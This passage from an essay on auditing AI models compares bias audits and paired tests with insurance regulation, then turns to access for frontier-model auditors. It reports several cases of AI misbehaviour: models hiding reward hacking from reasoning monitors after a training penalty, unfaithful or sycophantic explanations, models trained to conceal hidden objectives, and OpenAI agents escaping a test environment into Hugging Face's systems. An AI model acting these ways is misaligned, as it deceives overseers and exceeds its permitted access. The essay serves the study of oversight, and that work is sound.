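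GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected a bias against minorities and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the starting point is a single 2023 model, and several models from after 2024 still had gaps.

As with the Italian insurers, differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap, gave the two applicants different decisions in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Every later model, including those with no significant gap, gave different decisions in at least 547 pairs. Race might help Black applicants for some jobs and hurt them for others. The models might also react to particular names, or give different answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, treated the answers as deterministic and reported no control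 pairs, so these explanations remain open. Pairs with two different white names would have been a useful control.

Results from other recent tests are more consistent on gender than on race. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored Japanese résumés higher when they carried a woman's name. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés in which models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

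The direction of a model's bias can also depend on which output the auditor tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 approved women 2.12 points more often than men in the test by Gao and colleagues, while the DeepSeek model in the salary experiment assigned higher pay to a male name, title and pronouns. The two experiments may have used different versions of the model. Still, an employer that used one model both to choose candidates and to suggest their pay could favour women at the first step and men at the second. An auditor who tested only one step would then be wrong to assume that the other had the same bias.

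### Sponsored answers

Hiring tests use edits to check whether a model relies on protected traits. Similar edits can reveal whether a chatbot's advice serves someone other than the user, a concern that has grown as chatbots carry advertising. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to AI Overviews in desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began an ad pilot in ChatGPT in January 2026 that reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks.

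Suppose a provider promises that advertising doesn't influence its chatbot's answers. Whether it means this as an absence claim or a no-effect claim, it could still have trained the model on material that favours its advertisers. Editing the prompt wouldn't reveal that, because the influence would already be in the model.

*Just Ask for a Table* tested sponsored recommendations in 12 models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment, and reports that users can defeat them by adding a request for a table, which takes about 30 tokens. An auditor might naturally ask for a table to make product advice easier to compare, and could then miss sponsorship's influence on users who ask in ordinary sentences. The test establishes that sponsorship can affect a model's recommendations, but not that paying for an ad changes what ChatGPT recommends.

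Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited three consumer AI services, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, by collecting 1,536 responses to questions about products. For the same question, the ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots shared an average of only 5.4% of the websites they displayed as sources, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none in common. So the advice draws on very different material depending on which chatbot a person uses. But the two may simply search the web differently, so this result neither supports nor refutes a promise about advertising.

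An outside auditor can't edit the sponsor out of a commercial chatbot's hidden prompt, but it can ask the same questions before and after a company starts advertising, and track a similar company that doesn't advertise. Suppose the chatbot recommends the advertiser in 30% of answers before and 42% after, while the other company rises from 30% to 35%. The advertiser gained 7 points more, but that wouldn't prove that advertising was the cause, because companies often advertise when they have a new product, which might deserve more recommendations anyway. A regulator could get much stronger evidence by ordering the provider to run the same prompts with and without the advertising information.

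### Who is asking, and in what state

Answers can also depend on the user. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same clinical information in three framings and compared the mental health treatments they recommended. What the models recommended, and how much, changed with who was asking and how the question was framed, across developers and model generations.

That is reliance in the narrow sense, but it isn't necessarily a fault. A psychiatrist and a patient's mother should get different explanations. Requiring the whole answer to stay the same is the wrong standard for inputs like these, and the auditor first has to decide which parts should. The same problem arises in insurance, where a price may vary with an input only if cost justifies it.

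An auditor could test how a chatbot responds to distress by editing a message that asks which life insurance policy to buy. The edited version adds, "I haven't slept properly since my husband died in March." A gentler tone or a suggestion to talk to someone would be welcome, but a more expensive policy would be harder to defend. The auditor should therefore record the price and type of policy recommended, not just whether the text changed. The comparison version needs an extra sentence too, such as "I've been repainting the kitchen since March", because any added sentence might alter the answer. Both versions should also state the same income, debts and dependants, since a bereaved person may have different insurance needs. If the bereaved user gets more expensive recommendations across many such cases, the auditor has evidence that the chatbot responds to distress in a way that could exploit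 it.

The effect of a user's opinion is easier to test when the question has a correct answer, because the opinion shouldn't change the model's answer. Research cited in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers their users suggested, a tendency known as sycophancy. An auditor can measure it by asking the same question with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one.

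### Asking the model for its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text reliably mentioned the inputs that affected the answer, auditors could read it instead of running thousands of pairs.

Karvonen and Marks compared the hiring decisions in their experiments with the model's stated reasoning. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. They found only neutral grounds for the decisions, and no acknowledgment that either trait was a factor. Chance may explain some of the 63 changes, but it can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

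Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question once as it stands and again with a clue that points to one answer. When the clue changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}.$$

Chen and co-authors did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations were longer than faithful ones, so the detail in an explanation isn't evidence that it is complete.

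Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints influenced 10,276 answers. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some models acknowledge hints much more often than the two Chen tested. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for sycophancy hints. Because the sycophancy rate was one of the lowest, an auditor checking for flattery has less reason to rely on a model's acknowledgements.

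These rates are less certain than they look. The total number of runs (498 × 7 × 12) works out to exactly one run without a hint for each question and model, so there was no second one to show how many answers would have changed anyway. The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young had earlier applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 answers, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

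Auditors may not even see the reasoning. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. Young interprets this as suppression, though the answers might also mention the hint less often because they are shorter. Either way, an outsider who sees only the final answer misses most of the evidence.

Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have looked for the same problem without them. One sign, described in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A. At least one explanation must be wrong, and something other than the rivers'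 lengths probably affected the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better, but still weren't entirely faithful.

Some researchers reply, correctly, that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being complete. An auditor can use it to choose inputs to test, but not to rule any out. If a model writes that it marked an applicant down for living in South, the auditor has an excellent reason to edit the address and see what happens, but the auditor should run that test even if the model never mentions the address.

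### Google's training penalty

Training can make a model less likely to mention in its written reasoning what it relied on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

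Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

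Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. An outside auditor usually can't check whether a developer follows such a policy, and a developer can break it by mistake, as happened here. Before treating a model's reasons as evidence, the auditor should ask for records of what the training rewarded and penalized, including any runs in which the grader could see the reasoning. The auditor doesn't need those records to test the model by editing its input, because that test compares the model's decisions rather than its explanations.

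## Looking inside a language model for the information it uses

Editing a résumé can show that a college's name changes a model's decision, but not whether the model responds to race or to prestige. An auditor who can see inside the model can investigate which it is. A language model converts the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer until the final layer determines the next word. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, control how each layer revises the activations.

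Activations can contain information that the model never uses. Suppose a pricing model's activations come down to two numbers: $s$, which is 1 for customers in South, and $g$, which is 1 for members of group B. The model calculates

$$\text{price} = 120 + 60s + 0g.$$

An auditor who found $g$ could identify everyone's group perfectly, but changing $g$ would not change any price. The auditor needs a probe to find such information and an intervention to show that the output depends on it. In an intervention, the auditor alters the activations and checks whether the output changes.

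### Finding information with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something, such as a user's gender, from a model's activations. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, did this with three open-weight chat models:

1. They wrote short introductions in which a user either states a gender or gives no information about it.
2. After each introduction they added "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the model's activations.
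3. They trained a linear probe on the recordings. It gives each possible answer $k$ a score, $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and picks the highest. Here $h$ is the list of activations, and the probe learns $w_k$ and $b_k$.
4. They tested the probe on introductions left out of its training.
5. They applied it to longer conversations about foods, hobbies and other topics that stereotypes link to one group.

In step 4, the probes reached 100% accuracy before the halfway point of each model's layers. This was an easy test because the introductions stated the answer, so a probe only had to pick up the word. The conversations in step 5 are more informative. When a user hadn't stated a gender, stereotypical topics shifted all three models towards the matching gender. Sometimes this happened even when the user had stated a different gender at the start, for example when a man went on to discuss clothing design.

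None of this shows that the inferred gender affected the advice users received. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up something correlated with the trait instead of the trait itself, and that the model's later layers may never use the information the probe detects. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a probe that detects true statements relies on the same information as the model's own true-or-false answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from thousands. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing those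 shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. So most of the probe's top features had little effect on the model's answers.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects and found information in the middle layers that influenced the count but that probes could barely detect. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from parts of the image that no longer affected the answer.

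### Two cautions from insurance

Insurers face the same problem when they use a language or image model to turn a claim note or photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that they feed into a pricing model. A photograph of a damaged roof may also show expensive cars, and the wording of a note may reveal the customer's language background. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, gives two cautions for checking such inputs.

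An embedding may still contain a trait that every probe tried has failed to recover, because another kind of probe might find it. The trait may also be recoverable only when the embedding is combined with the insurer's other data. Blier-Wong therefore proposes predicting the trait from the ordinary inputs alone, from the embedding alone, and from both together. If the combination does best, testing only the embedding would have understated how well the trait can be predicted.

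Suppose an insurer removes the photograph embedding from its model and premiums in South fall by 20. The embedding carried information about roof damage, parked cars, nearby trees and much else, so the auditor can't attribute the decrease to any one of them. To isolate one trait's effect, the auditor has to remove much less than the whole embedding.

### Removing one direction

Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in a model's activations, meaning a particular combination of the numbers. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, then $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activations $h$ point along it. An auditor can reduce that component while leaving the rest alone:

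$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the component disappears.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether hints about a user's race, gender or age influence film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and took the average difference in the model's activations as the direction for that trait. In one test on Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction cut the share of recommended films associated with the cued race by 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction changed it by 0.1 points. The random direction is a necessary control because almost any interference with a model's activations might change its output.

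The 13-point result used $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the signal and quadruples its size instead of just removing it, so a component of 4 becomes −16. The experiment therefore shows that changing the signal along this direction changes the recommendations, but the 13 points may overstate how much the model relied on it in ordinary use. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate race from topic, since someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get films related to Kwanzaa whatever race the model infers.

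Even a single direction may not isolate one trait. The intervention significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 tests on conversations with cues to two traits, and it left content linked to the other trait unchanged in only three of those seven. Removing gender from Mistral-7B worked well, but removing race from Qwen3-8B also reduced age-related recommendations.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

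Karvonen and Marks applied a gentler version of this method to the hiring gaps described in the previous section:

1. They ran each model on invented scenarios that signalled a person's race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and rescaled the result to get a direction $u$.
3. They found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along $u$.
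4. While the model processed a real résumé, they moved every activation $h$ to that midpoint:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u.$$

If the groups' averages along $u$ were 6 and 2, every activation would end up with a value of 4 along $u$, whatever name was on the résumé. The table shows the results for the four open-weight models. The last four rows are scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Before | After |
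|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in interview rates, with Meta's details in the prompt | Up to 11 points | Typically under 1 point |
| Racial gap with college affiliations, or with strict selection at General Motors | Up to 7.6 points | Typically under 2.5 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A broken model could also show no gap, for instance by rejecting everybody, but that didn't happen here. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, and only Gemma-3 12B lost much general ability.

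The college result is the most useful for an auditor. The direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges, yet neutralizing it greatly reduced the models' preference for candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse. This is good evidence that the preference depended on race and not only on prestige. It isn't conclusive, because the names that signal race may also signal other things, such as social class.

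The result depends heavily on which texts the auditor uses to find the direction. Suppose an auditor of the two-district model averaged the model's activations for actual customers in group A and in group B. The model receives only the district, so the difference between the averages would reflect where people live. Neutralizing that difference would set everyone's price to 150. In the bad-roads version, it would also remove the legitimate 50 charged for the roads. If the auditor instead used pairs that differed only in group, they would find no direction, even though the price difference in the original example is entirely a proxy effect. An internal intervention can show what information a decision depends on, but the auditor still needs data on costs to judge whether that dependence is justified.

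### Searching without knowing the target

Karvonen and Marks knew they were looking for race and gender. In 2025, Marks and a larger group of colleagues tested whether auditors could find something they had not been told about. The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal that objective. Three of four auditing teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

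This result is weak evidence for giving auditors the weights in particular, though people often cite it in favour of deeper access. Only one team failed, which could partly reflect skill or luck. The comparison also combines access to the weights with access to the training data, so it can't establish which of them helped.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers have used AI agents as the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

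| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | Raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Control of the reply's first words | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Chat | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Activations | 22.3% |

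In user sampling, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what kind of conversations the model was trained on. "Automated" means a helper model writes many varied prompts. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The three best tools don't use activations, but they all require more control than an ordinary chat window allows. A provider could help auditors considerably by giving them that control, without releasing any weights.

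Tools that use activations had mixed results. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. One reason is that the agent handled the evidence badly. For example, honesty steering, which pushes activations in a direction associated with honest answers, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent effort investigating them. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

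### Recovering which facts a decision uses

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question an insurance regulator would ask. The study used 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model's hidden rule used one to four of the facts. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the rest. Some models gave no explanations, some gave true ones, and some gave false ones that named irrelevant facts.

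| Auditor's extra information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any other method. When it didn't, relevance patching worked best. Like the plain gradient, relevance patching estimates how strongly the decision responds to each fact. The logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they most resemble, added almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measure. Whether the rule used a fact explained over half of the variation in relevance-patching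 scores but only about 2% of the variation in logit-lens scores, which depended mostly on which fact was being scored. The logit lens might give a car's colour a high score because the text mentions colour, even if the rule doesn't use it.

The logit lens may deserve a somewhat better score. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the training used in *Pando* had damaged the models' general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the models by another method, the logit lens improved most on those whose abilities had recovered most.

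Wang and colleagues planted biases in medical models, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of the models. All three internal tools they tried helped the agent find racial bias, but one of them, honesty steering, made it worse at finding age bias. An auditor shouldn't assume a tool that works for one trait will work for another.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from models' responses to a large set of mostly real user prompts, and used edits to find their causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. AI agents then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read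 activations gave them no advantage over the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when the edit changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues barred the agents from altering the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. A real auditor has no such restriction, so these tools, like a model's written reasoning, are best used to choose which edits to test.

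### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues studied how much access helps auditors by training automated auditors with different levels of access, numbers of queries, and computing budgets. They scored two of the tasks by how often the auditor ranked a dishonest response as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing would score 0.50.

- *Measuring a gap between groups.* Access to the internals of small classifiers helped little, while more queries helped much more. This makes sense, because equal outcomes is a claim about outputs.
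- *Catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input.* With only the final prediction the auditor scored 0.50, however many queries it made. Access to all the layers raised this to roughly 0.69 on average.
- *Detecting lies by large language models.* With 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, the auditor scored 0.90. With the last hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92, and with that layer and all 3,000 it scored 0.98. Deeper access added almost nothing.

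The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lie more access made them worse. Auditors should therefore give little weight to a high score from a developer's own detector unless they have tested the detector on new cases.

The best argument for giving auditors access to the weights is that some questions can't be answered without them. Karvonen and Marks could measure hiring gaps in GPT-4o and Claude from outside, but they needed models with public weights to test whether neutralizing race would close the gap. Training data might reveal influences that an auditor wouldn't think to test for, such as a large set of documents favouring an advertiser.

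Developers reply that access could expose trade secrets and private data. These concerns are reasonable. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders with only API access have extracted training data and trained imitations of leading models. Weights are even more sensitive because a developer can't recall a stolen copy.

But most of the tests above require calculations on the weights, which the developer could run for the auditor. It could run the auditor's résumés through its model with and without the race direction, and return only the decisions. For lie detection, it could supply a single layer's activations. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer ran the right model without tampering, though a cryptographic commitment and proof could in principle confirm this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes broad academic agreement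 that secure facilities can allow deeper scrutiny with limited risk, but also a gap between what is possible and what companies have put in place.

By late 2026, outside auditors' access to models depended mostly on the developer's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that government institutes in the US and UK had received deeper access to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, and that the non-profits METR and Apollo Research had run pilots with companies. Most other outsiders could use the models only through an API.

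Having auditors work at the developer's offices protects its secrets, but the developer can also use the terms of access to limit the inquiry. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, so they could not run even a simple paired test on it.

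## What insurance supervision offers to audits of frontier AI

State law entitles an insurance examiner to an insurer's records without the insurer's consent, and the insurer can't limit the inquiry to a fixed list of questions. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has few supervisors with such powers, and people who want to create some look to older industries for examples. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Insurance is a closer match in one respect, because its regulators have spent years reviewing predictive models built by others.

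Insurance regulators ask what a price depends on, while the best-known outside reviewers of frontier models mostly ask whether a model could cause a catastrophe. But both have to check a company's claims about a system the company knows far better than they do.

### Five points of comparison

| Question | Insurance pricing in US states | Frontier AI in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case? | The insurer has to support its rates | The developer writes its own assessment, and no reviewer has to accept it |
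| When is evidence due? | With the filing, which in many states comes before use | Around release, plus occasional risk reports |
| What is the ground truth? | Claims | Capability tests, staff surveys and the absence of a disaster so far |
| What triggers a new review? | A change in rates, a complaint or a scheduled examination | A new model or a new risk report |
| Who pays and employs the reviewers? | The state employs or hires them and often bills the insurer | The developer chooses them, and some work unpaid |

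Gathering evidence before a model is used matters more for frontier AI than for car insurance, because a catastrophe cannot be undone, whereas insurers can refund a wrong premium, as Homesite and the two North Carolina companies did. Current practice is roughly the reverse, with more emphasis on evidence before use in car insurance than in frontier AI.

Control over an auditor's appointment and the text of its report seems to matter more than whether the company pays for the audit. Upstart paid its monitor up to $1.75 million, but the monitor had the final say over its reports. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement, yet Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off. An insurer can object to an examiner's draft, but it can't choose the examiner or rewrite the findings.

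### What auditors can demand in December 2026

Among EU, California, New York and US federal authorities, only the European Commission has an express power to evaluate a frontier model itself. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts for this and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code.

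The detailed procedure is in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, published on EUR-Lex and in force since August 10. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers how providers must grant access and how the Commission selects experts, protects confidential information and runs proceedings that may end in a fine. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reported that the draft also covered access to model weights and infrastructure, which an auditor would need for some tests inside a model. All these powers belong to the Commission, so an academic or non-profit that it hasn't appointed can't demand anything under them.

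California and New York require large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk. California's act, as signed in 2025, also requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. An auditor can therefore check what a developer does against what it has published, much as an insurance examiner compares premiums with filed rates, but has no right to see the model.

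New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amended version in March that closely tracks California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and have the power to make rules. The department already oversees insurers' use of AI, so at least one regulator will be able to apply its insurance experience to frontier AI.

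No federal statute gives outside auditors a right of access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but an auditor can't enforce that pledge. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic modifies a federal proposal called the Frontier Act, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, whereas in a state with prior approval the insurer bears it.

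### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so its work is good evidence of what an outsider gets when a developer grants access voluntarily. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

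In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

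Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the public version would have been too reassured.

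METR's access has varied between engagements. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its results.

In November, METR published two documents based on extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. Access to private data made those conclusions better informed, but the redactions left the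 public with less evidence to check them against.

The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out nearly four months after that date, which limits its use as a warning even if it is correct.

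### Forbidding an input by name

The lesson from insurance that applies best to frontier AI is that banning a variable doesn't necessarily keep out the information it carries. The two-district insurer had no group column, but its prices still followed the group. Information can get in by another route even more easily with free text. A company could truthfully promise that its chatbot never receives a user's medical records, but a user's question about storing insulin on a long flight still suggests that they have diabetes.

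The coefficient-shift test carries over less well to frontier AI because it needs a list of inputs. The practical substitute is to have the company replace its promise that a signal is absent with a promise that the signal doesn't affect a named decision, such as "evidence of a health condition doesn't change which policy the chatbot recommends." An auditor can test this by editing prompts, but only for the signals the auditor thinks of.

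### Making the company justify itself

Insurers have to give a reason for each difference in price. A similar rule could work for a narrow use of a language model, such as screening résumés, without a complete list of inputs. The employer would name the facts that are allowed to affect the decision, such as qualifications and experience, and justify each one. If a paired test showed that some other fact changed decisions by more than an agreed amount, the employer would have to justify its use or fix the system. The auditor would not have to prove what the model inferred from an applicant's college or hobbies.

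Nobody could justify every input to a general-purpose model, but a developer could be required to justify its claim that the model is safe. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good test of what this requirement would change. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it.

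On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It eventually agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key domain. In effect, the reviewer supplied evidence that was missing from the company's case.

An insurance reviewer would have sent such a filing back with objections, even if the rate was plausible, and doing the same here would have been better. Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response to the review, so even a reviewer with no authority can correct errors. But the model was already in use, whereas an insurer in a prior-approval state would have had to wait for approval before using the rate.

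A developer could fairly object that insurers know how to produce the evidence their regulators want, while nobody yet knows how to prove a frontier model safe. A strict burden of proof might therefore amount to a ban. Michigan partly addresses this problem by letting insurers use anticipated losses to support new kinds of cover. A regulator could similarly accept a reasoned forecast for a new model if the developer states in advance which observations would prove it wrong and then reports them.

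### Fixing the threshold first

For half of the Illinois insurers, the result would have depended on which threshold the auditors chose, and Upstart and its monitor never agreed on a threshold. Choosing the threshold before the test prevents such disputes, but it doesn't prevent disputes about measurement.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

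Equivalence testing handles this sort of case better. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 2 and the estimate is 1.97. Passing requires the whole 90% interval to lie below 2, so the standard error must be under 0.02, about 1% of the estimate. It's hard to imagine anyone measuring the speed of research that precisely, so the right verdict would be "insufficient information" rather than "not yet".

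A threshold also needs a consequence that the company can't withdraw. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic's current safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be reasonable for a company with competitors, but an insurer can't waive a state's power to disapprove its rates by revising its own internal rules.

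### Sharing evidence in confidence

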